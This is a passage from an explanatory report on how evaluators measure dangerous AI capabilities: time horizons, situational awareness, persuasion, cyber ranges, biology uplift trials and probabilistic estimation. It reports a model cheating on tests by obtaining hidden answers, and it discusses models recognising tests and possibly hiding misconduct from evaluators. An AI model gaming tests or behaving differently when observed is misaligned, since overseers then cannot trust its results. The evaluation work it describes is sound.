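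Cheating also makes time horizons hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In some runs, the model got hold of hidden tests or answers. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust.

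The tasks are also cleaner than most real work. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear goals that a computer can check. METR found that time horizons grew at similar rates in other fields, but their lengths differed greatly. Faisal reports that the writer Ramez Naam used internal data published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate the horizon on real work. At an 80 per cent success rate, his estimates were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks at the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

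The size of this gap probably depends on the danger. Much of a cyberattack resembles METR's tasks, since an attacker quickly learns whether a step has worked. Running a covert organisation for months is more like the messy work that models do worse on. The same time horizon should therefore cause more concern about cyberattacks than about covert organisations.

### Knowledge of its own situation

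Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it, including how developers trained it and whether it is in a test or in real use. It matters mainly for threats from a model with goals of its own. For example, a model can't deliberately behave better under observation unless it has some idea of when people are observing it. A criminal who uses a model to write malicious software doesn't need the model to know any of this.

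The Situational Awareness Dataset, which Rudolf Laine and colleagues published in 2024, contains more than 13,000 questions. Some are about facts, such as what kind of system the model is. Others require the model to recognise its own writing, predict its own behaviour or judge whether text comes from a test or a real user. The testers ask each question in a plain form, then again after a short reminder that the model is an AI and should use what it knows about itself. All 16 models in the original study beat chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, scored far below the human baseline on some tasks.

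By mid-2026, testers could see situational awareness without a special quiz. METR observed a substantial degree of it in GPT-5.6 Sol during ordinary testing, including reasoning about the test environment.

This makes results on other components harder to interpret, because a good result is weaker evidence when the model can tell that it is in a test. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, compares the problem to the Hawthorne effect, in which people act differently because they believe someone is watching. METR was somewhat reassured by how overt GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR wrote that it might worry more if later models showed much less misconduct, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

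### Persuasion

Persuasion means changing what people believe or do. It is a component of fraud, phishing and the large-scale manipulation that some companies worry about, such as election interference. A model acting alone might also need to persuade people to do things it can't, such as physical work.

Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran one of the largest tests of AI persuasion, published in 2025, with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 models that tried to persuade them of a particular view, and then rated the statement again. The researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation to measure how much the model had changed opinions. Training models specifically to persuade made them up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made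 them up to 27 per cent more so. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

That is good evidence about the models of 2025, but only indirect evidence about the threats. Moving someone a few points on a survey about public spending is much easier than getting them to hand over a password, but a fraudster can try thousands of people and needs only a few to respond. METR's time-horizon tasks contain little that depends on other people, so the rapid growth in horizons during 2026 is not evidence that models improved equally at persuasion.

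### What the published lists contain

Companies mostly don't use these five abilities as headings in their safety frameworks. The table compares early and later frameworks with *A Systematic Approach to AI Risk Analysis Through Cognitive Capabilities*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong. The 2025 entries are the versions METR compared that December.

| List | What it covers | Skills, behaviours or outcomes |
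|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Help with catastrophic misuse; early autonomous capabilities | Outcomes and skills |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Broad skills, with levels often defined by outcomes |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; autonomous AI research; cyber operations | Mostly outcomes |
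| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Biological and chemical threats; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Mostly outcomes |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning research; misalignment | Outcomes and behaviours |
| Anthropic, July 2026 (AI research only) | AI progress at least twice as fast as before, plausibly because of AI | An outcome |
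| LessWrong proposal | Knowledge; physical capabilities; 15 to 50 cognitive capabilities | Skills and knowledge |

Weapons, cyberattacks and AI research recur most often in the company lists. Autonomy has become a narrower category, with OpenAI replacing "model autonomy" with "AI self-improvement". Companies disagree most about persuasion, which OpenAI dropped as a category and Google DeepMind covers as harmful manipulation. A model might need planning, tool use and situational awareness to reach the thresholds, but none of the lists use these as headings.

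Google DeepMind comes closest to defining its thresholds by prerequisites, because each one is the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause severe harm. Anthropic and OpenAI more often describe what someone could achieve with a model's help. Those outcomes are closer to what people fear but harder to measure. An evaluator can give a model a planning test in an afternoon, but can't directly observe whether the model would help a novice obtain a weapon.

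Anthropic's policy of July 2026 takes this furthest. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the AI research threshold when it observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the speed-up plausibly comes from AI automating the research. The threshold concerns the whole company's rate of progress, so no test of a single model could show whether it has been met. Cotra thought in early November that Anthropic had already crossed it, and the company said a few days later that it had, based on what it expected from future models.

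The LessWrong proposal starts from capabilities rather than harms. It divides every task into knowledge, physical capabilities and cognitive capabilities, and concentrates on the last because nearly every dangerous act requires some thinking. Evaluators would take a standard list of cognitive capabilities and ask what harms each combination might make possible. The author thinks this would reduce the temptation to look only for evidence of dangers people already believe in.

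That is an advantage, but a list of 15 capabilities has 32,767 possible combinations, and a list of 50 has more than a quadrillion. The author, who spent 30 to 60 minutes on the draft, accepts that the analysis may be intractable. The proposal also treats knowledge as harmless on its own, which is true only if nobody else can do the thinking. Knowledge may be the most important component for a skilled attacker who lacks one fact.

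### Are these abilities dangerous at all?

Burden objects that most "dangerous capabilities" are ordinary capabilities applied to a dangerous task. Writing malicious software, for example, takes programming skill, which defenders also use. Most people could do serious harm but don't, because of social norms and incentives. He would therefore prefer evaluators to look for the circumstances that predictably lead to dangerous behaviour. He also worries that a focus on dangerous abilities will distract evaluators from other failures, such as a medical system that gives some patients worse care.

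The objection is even stronger for general components than for cyberattacks. Customers want models that plan well and work for a week without help, and a model's score on these skills alone gives little indication of whether it will harm anyone. Shevlane and colleagues partly accepted this in 2023, when they left general skills such as web browsing off their list of dangerous capabilities.

But evaluators can use the same tests to rule danger out. If every route to a harm requires long autonomous work, a model that can't do such work on harmless tasks can't cause the harm alone. The tests' generality, which makes a high score uninformative, is useful here because evaluators don't have to foresee which route the model would take. METR's early protocol set a cautious threshold of one hour. METR thought a model with a horizon below that was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe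 through autonomous action, even if its developer later built a version with up to four times the effective computing power.

METR applied this argument only to autonomous systems, so it doesn't show that a chatbot giving a novice expert advice is safe. The argument also works only while models fail. GPT-5 was already well past the one-hour line in 2025, although the early protocol calculated horizons somewhat differently, and the models of late 2026 are far beyond that line.

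METR still judged in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. Without a reliable time horizon, it relied on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Tasks that require judgement may still reveal useful limits, but METR has few of them, and the newest models are already borderline on evaluation design. Once a model passes the general tests, METR's early protocol recommends pausing to develop more thorough and better-targeted ones, rather than assuming the model is dangerous. Those tests have to focus on a particular harm and what it takes to carry it out.

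## Breaking an attack into stages in cybersecurity and biology

For cyberattacks, evaluators can borrow a breakdown that network defenders used long before AI models could hack. The defence company Lockheed Martin divides a typical attack into seven stages:

1. Reconnaissance: learning about the target.
2. Weaponisation: preparing the tools for the attack.
3. Delivery: getting those tools to the target.
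4. Exploitation: using a weakness to get in.
5. Installation: securing a lasting foothold.
6. Command and control: directing the compromised machines from outside.
7. Actions on objectives: doing what the attacker came to do, such as stealing files.

The chain is useful to defenders because an attack needs every stage to succeed, so blocking any one of them stops it. A model's failure at one stage doesn't necessarily stop the attack, because the model's user may be able to complete that stage. Evaluators can instead ask how much easier the model makes each stage, and whether the stages it makes easier were the ones holding attackers back.

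### Where attackers get stuck

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) presents a method built for Google DeepMind to address that question. The researchers' main worry was that AI could make attacks much cheaper. Finding an unknown software flaw can take experts months, which has helped keep advanced attacks in the hands of well-funded groups. If a model could do much of that work, many more groups could afford such attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues compare the problem to measuring inflation. Evaluators could track the cost of a basket of typical attacks as models improve, much as statisticians track the price of a basket of typical goods.

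The team analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, across more than 20 countries, along with Google's data on other security incidents. Some attempts were mundane, such as looking up published software flaws or making a fraudulent email more persuasive. For the basket, the team then chose seven types of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. These were phishing, malware, denial of service (overwhelming a website so nobody can use it), intercepting communications, two kinds of attack on web applications, and attacks through previously unknown flaws. Google's threat analysts catalogued the AI attempts, so the data leave out any they didn't notice, which may have been the most skilful.

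For each type of attack, the team looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or expertise. The team used timelines of real breaches from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and asked experts to estimate how demanding each stage of past attacks was relative to the others.

Suppose an attack takes ten weeks, and the attacker spends six of them finding a way in. A model that cuts those six weeks to one halves the length of the attack. A model that eliminates a half-week stage saves only 5 per cent, however well it scores on tests of that stage. The first model also moves the bottleneck, because other stages now take up four of the remaining five weeks. Evaluators have to repeat the analysis as models improve, as Rodriguez and colleagues plan to do. The estimates also come from attacks by people, and a model may be slow at something that people find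 easy.

The team then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, on the bottlenecks with 50 "capture the flag" challenges from the private library of Pattern Labs, a security company. In each challenge, the model had to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text, using at most 30 commands. The challenges were not public, so the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. It solved 11 of the 50: both of the trivial challenges, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones.

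The model's success rate was 40 per cent on operational security (broadly, avoiding discovery), 30 per cent on developing malware, 11 per cent on gathering information and about 6 per cent on exploitation. These differences rest on very few tests. If each challenge belongs to one group, the percentages fit 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16, so one more success would have doubled the exploitation score. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the model may have done better at operational security because those challenges depended less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands. The higher score may therefore reflect the format of the challenges as much as the model's skill.

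They concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and that the AI of early 2025 mainly made attackers faster and let them work at a larger scale. They also concluded that the field's tests mostly covered exploitation and often left out reconnaissance, avoiding detection and keeping access after a break-in.

The security company Irregular tests models on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, which is much closer than a practice puzzle to the step that limits human attackers. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the OpenAI model succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones, up from 14 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category.

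The conclusion about speed and scale has lasted longer, at least for ordinary crime. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. AI was making attackers faster and more persistent and lowering their costs, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The agency attributed the lower costs largely to widely available hacking software and to cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. These attacks therefore indicate what criminals do with the AI they can easily get, and the strongest models may be able to do much more.

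### Attacking a whole network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges to find out what the strongest models can do. These are simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a complete attack by itself. It must plan a route, use what it learns at one step in the next, and recover when something fails.

One range, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The model averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best, Claude Opus 4.6. The three complete runs raise that average considerably, and in the other seven Mythos Preview must have averaged only about 18 steps, not far ahead of Opus 4.6. The average therefore understates the difference between a model that sometimes completes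 the attack and one that never does.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete a full attack simulation, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI saw this as part of a trend of hacking ability emerging as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, tests of those general skills should give some warning of progress in hacking, even when a developer isn't training its models to hack.

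AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has no planted route for models to find, unlike The Last Ones. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes it as a test of whether a model can discover and exploit an attack path in a business network whose design has been through a security review. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built the network with the security firm SpecterOps over five months and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

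AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run. A fault in AISI's infrastructure, unrelated to the model, cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
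| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The five-hour figure in the headlines comes from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. AISI had expected the range to stay difficult for much longer. It was also struck that the models got through by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of a high success rate on this network, since a model with a true success rate of 75 per cent would manage that only about 3 per cent of the time. The results are weaker evidence about other networks, because all twelve runs used the same one.

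Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the test conditions in full. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show what a member of the public could get GPT-6.2 Astra to do. The network had automated security controls but no security team to watch for intruders and respond. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to navigate. The models had no internet access. A setup mistake gave them more access to internal systems than AISI intended, but no login details, so they started much like an attacker who has just broken into a network.

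Even a whole-chain test can therefore leave out part of the chain. Zero Energy is a weak test of the delivery and first break-in stages, and it barely tests whether a model can stay hidden from people who are looking for it. Rodriguez and colleagues had complained in 2025 that tests neglected the ability to stay hidden, and AISI's hardest range still didn't measure it against a live security team. AISI plans to start the next version both outside and inside the network, which would show whether a model is good at breaking in or only at moving around afterwards.

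The starting position also matters for OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. A model meets the threshold if it can either develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from beginning to end, given only a high-level goal. AISI judged that its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models, particularly on the second condition. That seems reasonable, although "from beginning to end" is a generous description of attacks that started with a foothold. AISI also regards the results as a minimum for what these models can do.

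### What the whole adds to the stages

In a stage test, the testers usually do part of the attacker's work. In the challenges that Rodriguez and colleagues used, the testers gave the model a goal, a description of the environment and instructions for its tools. In an attack on a network, the model has to determine for itself when it has finished a stage and what the next should be. It also has to identify when something it found hours earlier has become useful, and abandon a route that isn't working. Separate stage tests don't measure these abilities.

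Irregular's results suggest how much they can matter. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 narrow, well-defined challenges at least once, but averaged 59 per cent on scenarios that require a complete attack. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because solving a challenge at least once is easier than solving it every time, and the scenarios may contain harder individual steps. GPT-6 Astra left little room for improvement on the narrow challenges, so the complete scenarios will reveal more about its successors.

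Removing the planted route also deals with a problem for any list of stages: the evaluators may have missed a way through. In Zero Energy, the models found attack paths that AISI hadn't planted, so the result doesn't depend on AISI having thought of every route in advance. The test also gives a cost for everything the model did between its foothold and its goal, which is close to the figure that Rodriguez and colleagues wanted for their basket. Evaluators can't get this figure by adding up separate tests, because those leave out the time a model spends on dead ends.

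Stage tests are more informative than overall results when a model fails. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but the overall result doesn't show whether it lacked one skill or many. AISI accepts that more time or different prompting might have been enough for it to succeed. The same model averaged 27 per cent on Irregular's complete scenarios, so it could finish some attacks. Defenders also need results by stage to decide which protections to strengthen. For example, if models make reconnaissance easy but are still poor at keeping access, defenders will probably get more protection for their money by finding and removing intruders.

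### The biological chain

Evaluators can't build a biological version of Zero Energy. A cyberattack can take place entirely on computers, so evaluators can run most of it on a simulated network. A biological attack requires knowledge, design, acquisition of materials and equipment, laboratory skill and release. Only the first two take place mainly on paper or a computer. Evaluators can test laboratory skill with harmless substitutes, but they can't responsibly rehearse acquiring dangerous materials or releasing an agent.

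Early studies therefore concentrated on knowledge. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed four studies that measured how much chatbots helped people plan an attack on paper. The first had about a dozen students and didn't compare the chatbot with the internet. A RAND Corporation study with 45 participants made that comparison and found no statistically significant difference in the quality of the plans. An OpenAI study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 undergraduates also found no statistically significant difference. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without giving full details. One consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, took part in three of the four studies.

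Peppin and colleagues argued that even a clear result would have settled little, because access to information is only an early stage. Someone who has learned what to do still needs specialist training, equipment and materials. By some estimates, about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. The researchers knew of no empirical study that connected better information to success at later stages. They called for "whole-chain risk analysis", which would examine how AI affects each stage and how the stages depend on one another. They also wanted to focus more on models built specifically for biology, rather than on every general-purpose model.

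They concluded that the models of 2024 posed no immediate risk. The evidence supported their call for better studies more than it supported this conclusion, since a small study can easily miss a moderate effect. They were right that a model's knowledge of biology is a poor measure of what someone could do with the model.

### Design and laboratory automation

By 2026, evaluators had moved from questions about biology to practical work. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave eight leading models software tools and three tasks, two in design and one in laboratory automation. A program checked the results. For comparison, the team paid biologists who could program to try the same tasks without AI help and with up to five hours per task.

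Every model beat the median expert on all three tasks. The experts' average scores ranged from 20 to 33 per cent, partly because they made programming mistakes as well as biological ones. The result therefore shows that the models are better than most of these experts at biology done through code within a few hours, but not that they are better biologists. The models did best on tasks with published methods and worst on a design task without any. Several models refused the design task in most or all of their attempts, so their ability at it is hard to judge.

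Liu and colleagues also tested whether the automation results held outside a simulation. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote a program for a laboratory robot, and a person ran it and passed back any error messages until it worked. All three experiments produced the intended result. This success rate was higher than in the simulation, probably because the model hadn't always checked its work there.

The team designed the tasks as steps along one possible route to harm, so that evaluators could eventually use them together to estimate success on the whole route. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the three tasks leave out many steps. Studies of people can be just as limited. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured how much AI helped 57 novices on eight sets of tasks, including ABC-Bench. The novices did all the work on computers, so the study covered knowledge and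 design but not laboratory skill.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested laboratory skill directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together represented the laboratory work of producing a virus. They received safety training but no scientific instruction, and had to work out the methods and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

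The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety filters were off, and everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in. The people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). With only nine successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect in either direction. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the AI group's likelihood of finishing ranges from about a quarter of the internet group's to 2.6 times it.

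Other measures favour AI slightly. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. This gap narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks, which the team chose after seeing the data, estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The range of that estimate, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1, which would mean no benefit.

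The trial most likely shows a modest benefit, which became visible because the work was broken into steps. But progress on the steps didn't lead more people to finish. An evaluator might have reported clear uplift from the steps alone, but would have reported none from the completion rate alone. Hong and colleagues argue that people who get further would be more likely to finish eventually. This is plausible but untested, because the trial ended after eight weeks.

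The participants also had advantages that a real attacker might lack. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial skipped the acquisition stage, and nobody had to work in secret. But a real group might be able to ask an experienced person for help, which the participants could not do.

### Knowledge or hands-on skill

The usual explanation for such results is that models can provide knowledge but not hands-on skill, meaning the practised movements and judgement that scientists learn in the lab. Some evidence from the trial is consistent with this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because videos show the hand movements involved. People in the AI group also came to see the models as less useful as the weeks went on.

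But the models also had gaps in their knowledge. They often gave wrong answers in the part of the work that depended most on design, including recommendations for the wrong materials. The AI group made its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Some participants may also have failed to get answers the models could have given. The need for hands-on skill can't be an absolute barrier, since five people finished without AI or a teacher.

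For the models of mid-2025, then, both knowledge and hands-on skill were probably bottlenecks. Knowledge has probably become less of one since. In ABC-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, got a perfect score on one of the design tasks, although the score is less certain because the model refused more than half of the attempts. If newer models make fewer design mistakes, more of the remaining difficulty will be in the hands-on work. Robots might make that work easier too, but those in ABC-Bench carried out only one routine procedure, and a person had to set up the machine and relay its errors.

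A further trial could distinguish between the two explanations by adding a third group that gets correct written instructions from an expert. If most of that group still failed, the bottleneck would be hands-on skill, and better chatbot advice would help little. If most succeeded, the bottleneck would be knowledge, which better models could supply.

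## Combining component results into one estimate

After evaluators test the stages of an attack separately, they have to estimate how likely the whole attack is to succeed. They seldom write this calculation down, but anyone who calls a model safe because it did badly on two of five stages has implicitly combined the results.

If every stage has to succeed, the chance of the whole is a chain of conditional probabilities:

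P(all stages) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₁ and S₂) × …

The vertical bar means "given that". The formula multiplies the chance of passing the first stage by the chance of passing the second for someone who has passed the first, and so on. The formula is always true, but evaluators often have only an overall success rate for each stage. Multiplying those rates is correct only if the stages are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the others.

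The weakest-link rule doesn't need that assumption:

P(all stages) ≤ the smallest of P(S₁), P(S₂), …, P(Sₙ)

An attack can't succeed more often than its hardest stage does. The two rates are equal if everyone who gets through the hardest stage also gets through all the others.

For alternative routes, the calculation multiplies the chances of failure instead. If R₁, R₂ and so on are the chances that each route works, and the routes are independent, then:

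P(at least one route works) = 1 − (1 − R₁) × (1 − R₂) × …

If two independent routes each work 30 per cent of the time, an attacker who has time to try both has a 51 per cent chance of success, compared with 30 per cent for one who can try only one.

### A worked example

Suppose an attack has five stages and a model passes each 80 per cent of the time. These numbers are illustrative.

| Assumption | Calculation | Chance of completing the attack |
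|---|---|---|
| Independent stages, one attempt | 0.8⁵ | 33% |
| Independent stages, three attempts, each from the beginning | 1 − (1 − 0.8⁵)³ | 70% |
| Stages succeed or fail together | 0.8 | 80% |
| Independent stages, three tries at each stage | (1 − 0.2³)⁵ | 96% |

The test results are the same in every row, so if an evaluator reports only the five scores, the combined estimate could be anywhere from a third to near certainty.

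Real stages usually fall between full independence and succeeding or failing together. If half of all attackers pass every stage and the other half pass each stage 60 per cent of the time, the average is still 80 per cent per stage, but a randomly chosen attacker has a 54 per cent chance of completing all five, compared with 33 per cent if the stages were independent. The chance is higher because an attacker who has passed four stages is probably one of the skilled ones, who will pass the fifth too.

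Retries help only if the failures happen by chance. If a model always fails at a stage, as GPT-5 did on some of METR's tasks, a hundred tries are no better than one, and the 96 per cent in the table would be much too high.

### How long chains mislead

Multiplying many estimates tends to make a risk look too small. One reason is that the stages depend on each other, as the skilled attackers illustrate. Another is that small errors compound. If ten stages each have a true success rate of 95 per cent, the whole attempt succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. An expert who is reluctant to sound that sure and estimates 85 per cent for each stage will get about 20 per cent.

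The number of stages is also partly the evaluator's choice. If each of the five stages in the example is split into two equal steps, each step should have a success rate of about 89 per cent, since 0.89 × 0.89 is roughly 0.8. But people who see ten steps that sound hard may well still assign 80 per cent to each, which lowers the total to 11 per cent although the attack hasn't changed. Forgetting alternative routes also lowers the estimate, because the calculation counts an attacker who goes around a stage as having failed.

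Leaving out a necessary step makes the estimate too high. If attackers pass the missing step one time in ten, the estimate is ten times too high. In the 2025 laboratory trial, 9 of 153 novices completed the core tasks, so an estimate for similar novices that stopped at the written plan and left out the laboratory work would have been about 17 times too high.

These errors can partly cancel, but an evaluator has no reason to expect that. It is safer to report both the weakest-link figure and the product, and to state the assumption that makes them differ.

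### The milestone method

In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the best-known attempt to apply the chain formula to AI agents. They wanted to estimate how likely a model was to complete long tasks related to self-proliferation that it almost always failed. If a model's success rate is 1 in 400, testers need about 400 runs to see one success.

The milestone method divides a task into steps that the model must complete in order. Testers start the model at each step with all earlier steps already done and measure how often it completes that step. They then multiply these rates to estimate how often the model would complete the whole task. If a task has two milestones and the model passes each one time in 20, only about five of a hundred full runs will get as far as attempting the second. Testing each milestone a hundred times gives much more information about the second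 for roughly the same effort.

One result from Phuong and colleagues shows how much multiplication lowers the combined estimate. Two early Gemini models attempted a task with four milestones, ten times from each starting point, and each failed all 40 of its runs. Phuong and colleagues had assumed beforehand that every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent was equally likely. On that assumption, ten failures give an average estimate of 1 in 12 for one milestone, and multiplying four of those gives about 1 in 21,000. The upper limit they reported was more cautious, but still below 1 in 2,700. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) later reanalysed this result.

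Forty failures at the complete task would have supported an upper limit of only about 1 in 11 on the model's success rate. The combined limit is lower because it assumes that the model must pass all four milestones and that its abilities at them are unrelated. The second assumption is doubtful, since a model that is better than expected at one programming step is probably better at the others too.

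### Checking it against measured success rates

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) tested the method on ten tasks that models could sometimes complete, so they could compare its estimates with actual success rates. They chose tasks that involved running code and solving logic and maths problems, and in which each step depended on the one before. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and each milestone 100 times separately, mostly with GPT-4o.

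The researchers graded the full runs in two ways. The first counted a run as a success only if the model submitted the right answer at every milestone in the right order. The method worked well under this rule, and the true rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5 per cent confidence interval for only one of the ten tasks. The second required only a correct final answer. Under this rule the method's estimates were too low, and the true rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks. In a task that involved following clues through a series of folders, the model found the final answer in 79 per cent of runs, but the method estimated about 39 per cent.

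The model had reached the answer in ways that the milestones didn't include. It sometimes did steps in another order, guessed an intermediate result, or did the work without submitting it. In one problem about running speeds, the researchers expected an answer in kilometres per hour and the model worked in marathons per hour. All of these are missing "or" links, and they appeared even in tasks chosen to have few of them. Someone trying to cause harm cares only about the outcome, so the second way of grading is the one that matters for safety.

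The estimates also depended on the solution from which each milestone started. On the hardest task, the model passed the first milestone in only seven runs, and its solutions were poor. When the researchers started the second milestone from those solutions, the estimate was too low, at about 0.1 per cent against a true rate of 1 per cent under strict grading. When they started it from a solution written by a person, the estimate was too high, at 4.3 per cent. The error was largest, in relative terms, on the task where success was rarest. Dangerous capability tests are mostly about rare successes, and results from ten tasks with success rates of 1 per cent and above are weak evidence of how well the method works at 1 in 10,000.

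Phuong and colleagues used another method when a model never passed a milestone. At each step the model proposed several actions, ranked by how likely it was to take them, and an expert picked the first that would make progress. Choosing the action in position i multiplied the estimated chance of success by 1/(i × (i + 1)). This halved the estimate even when the model's first choice was right, so ten such steps brought it below 1 in 1,000. Højmark and colleagues found that the estimates had little relation to actual success rates. On one very simple task, the model succeeded 96 per cent of the time, but the method estimated 0.4 per cent.

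### Rare events and repeated attempts

No single method seems to have replaced milestones. For some dangers, evaluators no longer need such a method, because models now succeed often enough that evaluators can count the successes directly. AISI, for example, could count how often GPT-6.2 Astra got through its hardest simulated network. Where successes are still rare, researchers have worked on two weaknesses of the milestone method, its fixed list of steps and its failure to account for retries.

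Højmark and colleagues recommended borrowing from the statistics of rare events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) builds on one technique from that field, adaptive multilevel splitting. The technique starts with many random samples and scores each by how close it comes to the event. It discards the samples that score below a cut-off, copies the survivors, and changes the copies at random while keeping their scores above the cut-off. It then raises the cut-off and repeats. If half the samples survive each of ten rounds, the estimate is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000.

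The estimate is still a product of conditional probabilities, but nobody has to choose the route in advance, because the technique keeps any sample with a high enough score. It needs a score that rises as the event gets closer. Such a score is easy to define when the event is a number passing a threshold, but much harder for an agent halfway through a cyberattack, where a model that seems stuck may be one idea away from success.

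Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues studied retries. They asked what a record of nothing but failures implies about a model that can keep trying, and found that the answer depends mostly on what a failure erases. Let p be the chance of passing each milestone, k the number of milestones and B the number of attempts, where each try at one milestone counts as an attempt. If p is small and B is large, the chance of finishing is approximately:

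- B × pᵏ, if every failure sends the model back to the beginning
- (B × p)ᵏ / k!, if the model keeps every milestone it has passed

Here k! is 1 × 2 × … × k, which is 24 for four milestones. With four milestones, a 1 in 1,000 chance at each and 100 attempts, the chance of finishing is about 1 in 10 billion if each failure erases all progress, and about 1 in 240,000 if the model keeps its progress.

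They applied this to the 40 failures of the early Gemini models and calculated how many attempts a model could make before they could no longer say, with 97.5 per cent confidence, that its chance of finishing was at most 1 per cent. The answer is 185 attempts if failures erase all progress, but 10 if the model keeps its progress. Ten is very few for software that can run all night, and the second case is closer to how agents work, because an agent that has found a password or saved a working program still has it when the next step goes wrong.

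Stronger assurances quickly require more testing. To support a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of any success across a million attempts at a four-milestone task, testers would need about 1,200 failures and no successes if the model starts over each time, and about 16 million if it keeps its progress. Even a long record of harmless-looking test results may therefore be weak evidence about what a model could do with time and saved files.

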